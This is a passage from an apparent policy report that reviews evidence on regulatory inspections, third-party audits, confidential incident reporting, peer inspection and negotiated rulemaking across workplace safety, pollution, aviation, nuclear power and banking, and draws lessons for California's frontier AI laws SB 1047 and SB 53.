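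Levine (2012), testifying to Congress, compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial, which slightly overstates the similarity. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn names, so they built their comparison group by matching firms on characteristics such as industry and region. The Department of Labor therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and its evidence as moderate, but noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

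Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose which of many dangerous workplaces to inspect. In a later study, the same team examined 13,251 of these workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports 3% fewer serious injuries at the chosen workplaces over four years. A gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. The study found no significant effect on business outcomes.

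The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9% fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection. Part of the difference is that OSHA inspected only 80% of the workplaces it had chosen and also visited 24% of the others within three years. A rough correction for both raises the 3% to about 5%, and the longer period and different methods may explain the rest. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The lack of visible damage to business weakens one of the usual reasons for fighting regulators over inspections.

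### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A government short of inspectors can make firms hire private auditors instead. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996 for plants with high pollution potential, which choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Taking the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors were not taking them.

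Working with the state's pollution board, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, averaging 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
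- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. False reporting is easiest to see in the readings for airborne particles, where an auditor inventing a number would usually pick one slightly below the limit.

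| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules. This is strong evidence that the terms of employment made the difference, because the same firms behaved differently depending on who had hired them.

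Plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Moderate polluters therefore had little new reason to clean up when auditors reported honestly. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine.

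The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison over time wasn't randomised. The rules also seem to depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could easily take a higher fee without improving their audits, and checks would have less effect if lenient auditors could still win more clients.

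### Predictable and unpredictable checks

None of these studies randomly varied how much warning firms received, so the evidence on predictability is indirect. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance under both sets of rules, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the day. The repeat readings were harder to prepare for because auditors knew that one reading in five would be repeated, but not which one or when.

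Late in the trial, the researchers also sent checkers to some plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect them. Auditors who had recently seen a client checked reported more accurately at those plants afterwards. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative, but it suggests that auditors respond to the mere possibility of a check. A regulator can choose firms by lottery, publish the odds of an inspection and keep the date secret. This should also cause less resentment than surprise visits at an official's discretion, because a firm chosen by lottery has little reason to complain that it was singled out.

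### Random inspections and regulators' discretion

The same researchers measured a drawback of lotteries in a second Gujarat experiment, which ran alongside the first. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes the design. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 were guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The other 479 stayed under the ordinary regime, in which officials decided whom to visit. The 481 plants were inspected more than twice as often as the others.

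Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) suspected that the random visits went to the wrong plants. Officials using their own judgement visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In simulations, the inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the assumptions of an economic model fitted to the experiment.

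Discretion over which workplaces to inspect would have helped in the United States too. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine learning model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

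These results support the optimists' claim that disclosure helps regulators to target enforcement. The Gujarat officials chose their targets fairly well even though Duflo and colleagues judged their information about pollution to be poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. But officials who can choose which firms to inspect can also spare their friends, and neither experiment tested whether firms resent a targeted visit more than a random one. A sensible compromise might be to target most inspections and choose the rest at random, so that any firm could be inspected and the regulator can check whether its suspicions are accurate.

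### Publicised violations

The evidence on publicity comes from a quasi-experiment, in which an administrative rule rather than random assignment separated similar firms. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off of $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The agency's director called this "regulation by shaming". Workplaces fined just above and just below the cut-off are probably similar, but local journalists are more likely to hear about the fines above it.

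Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to study other workplaces nearby. The method works only if nobody adjusted penalties to move them across the cut-off. Such adjustment seems unlikely, since OSHA had not announced the rule publicly. Johnson's 2017 draft also found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side of the cut-off, and no effect at a series of made-up cut-offs.

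Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average. Dividing that drop by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release itself, which Johnson put at 1.68 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

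These figures are large but imprecise. The margin of error on the 1.68 runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.9, and the top of that range exceeds the average number of violations per workplace. The estimated effect also falls to 0.66 fewer violations when the radius is widened to 50 kilometres. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size. The draft also reports fewer inspections triggered by deaths or multiple hospitalisations near publicised workplaces, so the improvement was probably not just better paperwork.

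Publicity reduced violations sharply in areas with strong unions but not where unions were weak. Neighbouring employers did not focus on the particular violations described in the press release, as they might have if they had read it as a guide to what inspectors would look for next. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. If that is right, a public register of AI safety failures would deter very little unless customers, employees or investors acted on it.

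Evidence about the publicised workplace itself is weaker. Later inspections there found 1.4 fewer violations, but when inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents are excluded, the estimate falls to 0.64 and could be due to chance. This weakness matters for studying conflict because the publicised company has the most reason to be angry with the agency.

### Less harm does not necessarily mean better relations

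These studies mainly measured injuries, pollution, violations and business performance. If a firm repaired its guardrails but contested every fine, these measures would record only the repair.

Gujarat's filing records come closest to measuring resistance. Around 30% of plants failed to submit an audit in a typical year, even though they could be closed for it. Some protested that the requirement did not apply to them, and others chose to take the risk. Stricter auditing caused no obvious wave of refusals within two years. Under the new rules, 70% of plants filed in each year, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the old rules, and neither difference is statistically significant. However, plants also had other reasons for not filing, such as having closed.

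The old system had also caused conflict. Industry sued, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits on the ground that the pollution board did not follow up on them. The board made little use of the reports because it believed they were false, and plants understandably resented paying for them. Companies can apparently be driven to sue over a disclosure duty because it is useless, not only because it is intrusive.

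Publicity might also move conflict elsewhere without reducing it. If employers improve safety because they fear their workers' reaction, the agency may face less resistance while labour relations get worse. Johnson's results are consistent with this but don't test it.

A larger limitation is that these trials did not rely on companies to report their own problems, whereas many AI transparency obligations do. OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, and in Gujarat someone other than the plant took the readings. The trials therefore provide some evidence about the effects of better detection, but almost none about the ratchet effect. Publicising violations that inspectors find may deter other violations, but companies may become less willing to admit violations if those admissions are publicised.

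### Applying the results to frontier AI

The finding about auditors probably transfers best to AI, because it depends on a conflict of interest, not on anything specific to pollution. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict exists in every market for third-party audits. They suggest that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully in concentrated markets, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also think longer assignments may suit complex businesses, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's systems. Frontier AI developers are surely complex in this way, but a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to become attached to the client.

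Running a similar trial on AI developers would be very hard. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for stricter audits, there would be 20 possible choices, so the three audited developers would outperform all the others by luck alone one time in twenty. Any less clear-cut result would be even easier to get by luck. The regulator could randomise something smaller, such as which of a developer's safety tests an outside team repeats. But a company that knew any test might be repeated would probably take more care with all of them. This would improve safety, but comparing the repeated tests with the others would no longer show the full effect of the outside checks.

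Choosing which firms to inspect matters a great deal when a board oversees 20,000 plants but hardly at all when there are only six firms, so an AI regulator's discretion would instead concern which models and claims to examine. Publicity might also add less, since OSHA's press releases alerted managers to a risk they had not known about, while frontier developers already follow one another's troubles closely. On the other hand, skilled AI researchers who can easily leave for a rival may have the kind of leverage that unions gave workers in Johnson's study.

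Measurement is a more basic obstacle, because AI has no agreed unit of harm. The checkers in Gujarat could return to the same pipe and measure the same pollutant by the same method, but two competent teams may reach different conclusions about whether an AI model is dangerous. A bonus for accuracy would therefore have no reliable benchmark. Narrower facts are easier to check, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or had a promised safeguard working on launch day.

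The trials were also slow. The auditor experiment took two years, and the OSHA study followed injuries for five. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced its model several times, and possibly the tests too. An AI trial would need outcomes that appear within weeks, such as how long a developer takes to correct a fault after an evaluator reports it.

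## Cooperative oversight in aviation, nuclear power, banking and environmental rulemaking

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, banks and pollution have spent decades trying to get firms and their employees to share information voluntarily, usually in exchange for leniency, confidentiality or a say in the rules. Nobody assigned these arrangements at random, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of other changes. But they lasted long enough for failures to emerge, and investigators have documented those failures well.

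### No-blame reporting in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the poor information sharing that a 1974 crash investigation revealed.

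The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and aircraft, began inviting reports in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA, the space agency, to receive them instead. NASA cannot suspend anyone's licence, so the FAA expected people to tell it more. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a description of what happened, with their name on a detachable strip.
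2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it on to investigators and the FAA with the name attached.
3. For every other report, staff may contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it and keep no copy.
4. Staff delete any details that could identify the people involved, alert the FAA to urgent hazards and publish what they learn.

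The FAA cannot use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still act on a violation it discovers in another way. Suppose radar shows that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude. The FAA may record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove, with the returned strip, that they reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The error must also have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal a lack of competence. Critics called the removal of immunity "a return to ignorance" when the FAA proposed narrowing the protection in 1979.

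Pilots and others have since filed well over a million reports, and the FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality while NASA has run the system. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so the system does not depend on public spirit. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish, because engines, navigation and training also improved over the decades in which flying became far safer. And because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about a hazard may mean only that people have become more willing to report it.

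### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

The FAA sets the safety requirements for new aircraft and issues their certificates, but a programme mandated by Congress lets it delegate some of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives examined parts of a design on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll, so the agency did not have to hire its own expert on every component.

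The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft included MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS on both flights.

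*The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions about MCAS, concealment of crucial information from the FAA and conflicts of interest among the authorised representatives. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee's investigators found that one representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not reported them to the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the committee's reports, but a later admission by Boeing supports the central claim of concealment. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

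The law also did not require Boeing to tell the FAA or its customers that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee's staff thought the episode was a strong reason to require such disclosure. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told Good Morning America that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe".

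Until 2018, relations between Boeing and the FAA would have looked excellent if measured by lawsuits and refusals. The FAA had delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, and the arrangement ended in a criminal charge against the company, a 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX in the United States and a new law that tightened delegation. Those employees faced a stronger version of the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat, because auditors there could at least find another client.

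### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In a typical inspection, a team that includes engineers borrowed from other utilities spends about two weeks at the plant, mostly watching people work. The team discusses its findings with the managers, who must say how they will fix each problem. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, and the utilities' mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums.

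The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one utility's plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the industry's support for INPO to the recognition that any one utility's actions affect the rest.

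After interviewing more than a hundred people, Rees found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling and credited INPO with much of the improvement that followed. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the NRC was also writing stricter rules and stationing more inspectors at plants, so the fall doesn't show how much INPO contributed.

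At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, private peer pressure seems to have worked much better once a public regulator had shown that it would close a plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticisms to the utility's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

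Neither INPO nor the NRC was reliable, however. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's inspectors had missed the damage. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, then agreed to let it run until February 2002. The plant's operator later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information while arguing for the extra time.

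Secrecy also made the arrangement hard for outsiders to judge, and people living near a plant still cannot look up its INPO rating. In 1990 two members of Congress asked government auditors to examine the relationship between the two bodies, which led to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

### Resident examiners in banking

The largest American banks have government examiners working on their premises all year. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to these examiners. Bank examiners can demand almost any document and question any manager. They rate the bank on matters such as capital, management and access to cash, and send it a list of problems to fix. The law forbids the bank to disclose the ratings or the list, partly because news of a bad rating could start a run. If the bank doesn't fix the problems, supervisors can escalate,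 much as in the enforcement pyramid, from private agreements to public orders, fines and limits on growth.

Economists have found fairly good evidence that closer supervision reduces risk. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, even if they would rank much lower in another district. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that banks that received this attention held less risky loans than similar banks elsewhere, without growing more slowly or earning less. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a case in which supervision weakened. In 1983 a supervisor of savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners left rather than relocate. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than those in other districts.

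Supervisors also differ in how lenient they are. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two rate the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. The evidence suggested that state examiners were more lenient out of concern for the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no sign of regulatory capture in which state examiners protected their chances of a job in banking.

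Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners knew about serious weaknesses in how it managed risk and had begun preparing an enforcement agreement the previous summer, but they had not delivered it when the bank failed. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

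Michael Barr, who wrote the review, favoured stricter regulation and had reason to blame the looser policy of earlier years, but the list of unresolved findings is hard to dismiss. Access and confidentiality had given the examiners much of the information they needed, but the process for acting on it was too slow. Because the findings were secret, depositors could not put pressure on the bank until it was too late.

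### Negotiating environmental rules

Supervisors and inspectors try to improve compliance with existing rules, while negotiated rulemaking is meant to prevent conflict earlier by having the affected parties help write the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes the process under a 1990 law. The agency may hire a "convener" to identify everyone with a significant stake. The agency then publishes a list of proposed negotiators, and anyone left out has at least 30 days to object or apply. A committee, normally of no more than 25 people and including someone from the agency, meets with a neutral chair and tries to reach unanimous agreement. If it succeeds, the agency usually publishes the draft for ordinary public comment before making it final. The agreement is not binding, and any participant may still sue.

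Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to be faster. An early comparison by Kerwin and Furlong seemed to confirm this, but it included only four negotiated rules. When Coglianese examined all 12 that the EPA had finished by the end of 1996, most of the apparent time savings disappeared.

| EPA rules | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Four negotiated rules, in the early comparison | 778 days | 868 days |
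| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 days | 777 days |
| The same 12 plus three unfinished ones, counted to the end of 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,104 days |
| Significant EPA rules in general | 1,108 days | 872 days |

The comparison somewhat favours negotiation, because Coglianese measured time from the public announcement, which left out months of preparation. Negotiators also had to spend far more hours on each rule.

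Six of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged in court, compared with about a quarter of EPA rules overall and 35% of significant rules under two major statutes. Politicians and scholars had long repeated that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, but Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. The 35% rate is probably the better comparison, since the EPA did not negotiate trivial rules. At that rate, six or more of 12 rules would be challenged by chance about one time in five, which further weakens the case that negotiation causes lawsuits.

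One of the rules, on cleaner petrol, led to lawsuits despite a consensus agreement that the press had reported as nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the talks, and the oil company Texaco had both sued because the EPA would publish data about individual refiners that they considered confidential. The agency eventually agreed to release only part of the data. A trade association of fuel hauliers also sued, because the rule made its members liable for bad fuel and nobody had represented them in the negotiation. Coglianese concluded that formal negotiation can create new disputes, including over who takes part and what the agreement meant.

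Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped design the procedure, disputed the findings on both timing and lawsuits. He argued, for example, that one rule took five years partly because Congress rewrote the underlying law after the talks. Coglianese accepted this but replied that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001), a response to later criticism, he also rejected Harter's argument that speed and litigation mattered less because negotiated rules were better, saying Harter had no credible evidence for it. Harter seems to have a point about the lawsuits. In the petrol case, the EPA settled several challenges by correcting narrow provisions, which is a much milder conflict than a court striking down the whole rule.

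The strongest evidence for defenders of negotiated rulemaking comes from interviews. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, reported that participants in negotiated rulemakings learned more, thought the resulting rules were better and had less conflict with the agency than participants in ordinary ones. 95% also named something they disliked, so they were not simply being polite. But smaller groups found the costs hard to bear. Langbein had also helped run the interviews, and satisfied negotiators may have struck a bargain at the expense of people who did not take part.

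Agencies have largely stopped using negotiated rulemaking. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, cite a count of 63 negotiating committees from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. They found only 13 announcements of new committees over the next five years or so, 11 of which Congress had required. Schuck had proposed the idea in 1979 and still thought it useful where a moderate number of easily identified parties have clear, conflicting interests they can trade. Negotiations over national education standards did not meet these conditions, and several groups sued over who was on the committee.

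### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

The more successful schemes had a credible penalty in reserve. A pilot who hides an error can lose their licence, and the NRC showed at Peach Bottom that it would shut a plant. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had strong powers, but they used them too slowly for the threat to change the bank's behaviour. Frontier developers do not clearly face a comparable penalty. SB 53's maximum fine is tiny compared with what they spend on computing, and they may doubt that a regulator would withdraw a popular model. A smaller, faster penalty, such as a temporary bar on releasing the next model, might be more credible.

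Aviation and nuclear power also kept efforts to learn about safety problems separate from punishment. NASA collects reports but cannot punish anyone, and INPO keeps its ratings separate from the NRC's enforcement. Pilots still get no protection for crimes or deliberate violations. AI has no established equivalent of NASA's reporting system, though nothing about the technology prevents one, and NASA (2021) has presented the system as a model for other domains. Anonymity is the harder problem, because removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a detailed account of a failure at a frontier developer would often identify the company, and perhaps the team. A confidential channel would therefore probably work better for employees than for companies, and it would need to protect employees from their employers as well as from the government.

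Nuclear utilities had a financial stake in one another's safety because federal law requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at any one plant exceeds its own insurance. Most utilities in the 1980s also had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. AI developers have only some of the same reasons to help one another. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on them all. After a smaller failure, though, rivals could win over the company's customers, and the details of the failure might help them catch up technically. A legal duty to contribute to a common compensation fund would make developers more like the utilities by giving each a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

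Peer inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. INPO's engineers had run similar reactors for years, but AI evaluators still disagree about which tests show that a model is safe. Narrow operating practices, such as who can switch off a monitoring tool or how quickly staff investigate an alert, would be a more promising place to start, because engineers from different developers could probably agree on these sooner.

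In frontier AI, negotiated rulemaking seems better suited to technical questions, such as the format of an incident report or the deadline for filing it, than to deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept. On technical questions, developers and regulators have clear interests and something to trade. A dispute over catastrophic risk is more like the fight over education standards than a bargain over refinery emissions. There are at most a dozen major developers, so all of them could take part in negotiations, but the people their models might harm are much harder to represent.

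## Frontier AI disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier AI: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent disasters, while SB 53 mostly makes them publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. Both covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), so they affected much the same companies, but those companies fought SB 53 much less. Comparing the two bills is the nearest thing AI policy has to an experiment on whether a law's design affects how hard companies resist it, though a lot besides the text changed in that year.

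### How the two bills differed

The table compares SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train | Models over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
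| Before training | Security measures, a written safety plan and a means of shutdown | No separate duties |
| Before release | Test the model and add safeguards; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, with a redacted report published | None |
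| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the Attorney General could seek damages and court orders | No duty of care; the Attorney General can seek civil penalties |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger |
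| Confidentiality | Attorney General could demand unredacted plans and audits, which the public could not request | The public cannot request incident reports, summaries of internal risks or employees' reports |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the fine could have reached $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million whatever the model cost, but a company can be fined even when no one is at risk, for example for failing to publish a required document.

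SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the developer would then apply, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, but it requires the developer to follow the plan it publishes.

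Under California's SB 53, developers report incidents to an emergency office that does not prosecute anyone, a little like aviation, where pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA. However, SB 53 has no equivalent of the waiver of penalties for pilots, so a developer that reports an incident gets no protection from the Attorney General, who enforces the law. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, counts only if it leads to death or injury, and some of the incidents of 2026 fell outside the definition.

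### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 follows the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom requested when he vetoed SB 1047. It starts from the premise that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may act too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions, and government bodies then check their claims.

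Bommasani and colleagues thought disclosure alone would not be enough, because developers can disclose only what they know. They also wanted outsiders to evaluate models, partly because thousands of people are willing to and outsiders have fewer commercial ties to the developer. They recommended legal protection for those evaluators and for whistleblowers.

SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. The enacted law does not require audits. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but one that used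 none could apparently comply by saying so.

### Who opposed each bill

Most of the large developers that took a position on SB 1047 opposed it, though for different reasons. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it was a matter of national security and competitiveness. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

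Meta objected to a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist" and to duties it considered unrealistic for companies that release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. ThePrint reported that Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The whistleblower rules caused much less conflict. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

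Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. The legislature then dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it still worried about court orders before any harm, ambiguous audit rules and the short deadline for reporting incidents. The company thought the bill had met so much opposition partly because its supporters had been slow to take unnecessary burdens seriously.

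In July 2025 two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright, and CalChamber's coalition opposed it unless the legislature made changes. But Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed its route to harmonisation with federal rules.

The state senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before Wiener added the main disclosure duties in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so the vote is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

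### Whether the design explains the weaker opposition

CalChamber's coalition set out its objections to SB 53 in July 2025, so it is possible to check which ones the legislature accepted.

| What the coalition wanted | What the enacted law does |
|---|---|
| No duty to describe safety plans "in specific detail" | Drops the phrase |
| Companies can use their existing model cards instead of a new report | Allows it |
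| Less power for the Attorney General to decide which developers the law covers | Removes the power; another department makes recommendations to the legislature |
| No contractors in the definition of an employee | Protects only employees |
| Penalties for false statements only if they are intentional | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| More flexibility when an incident is still under investigation | Keeps the 15-day deadline but allows an amended report |
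| 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty | No such period |
| Coverage based on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | Keeps the size thresholds |

The legislature conceded much of this within about two months. The concessions fit the theory that companies resist particular duties and relent when those duties are removed. They also show that causation runs both ways, since SB 53 was mild partly because industry had opposed a stronger draft. A legislator who copied the final text could reasonably expect less resistance, but would be adopting terms that companies had largely won through negotiation.

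Two of the most prominent objections to SB 1047 apply equally well to SB 53. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models and exempts developers with lower revenue from most duties, yet Newsom signed it. OpenAI had argued that states should leave frontier AI to the federal government. SB 53 is also a state law, though it partly addresses this objection because it allows California to let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead. Either these objections were never decisive, or something other than the text of the legislation had changed.

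One possible explanation is the extra year of debate. By the time SB 53 reached the governor, he had the expert report he had requested, so he could sign the bill as the product of that process. Lawmakers and lobbyists had already argued at length about thresholds, audits and open-source models.

Companies had also started doing much of what the law would require. In 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that some developers still had no safety plan and that others were vague about theirs. By the time SB 53 passed, the legislature had found that the major developers were publishing frameworks voluntarily. Meta had published its first in February 2025. A duty to publish adds little burden for a company that already does so, and it also applies to competitors that don't.

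The third explanation is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. A company that expects Congress to override state rules has less reason to spend money fighting them. It might want a mild state law as a model for the federal one. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that SB 53 ended a years-long lobbying battle and immediately became a top target in Washington, so some of the conflict may have moved there.

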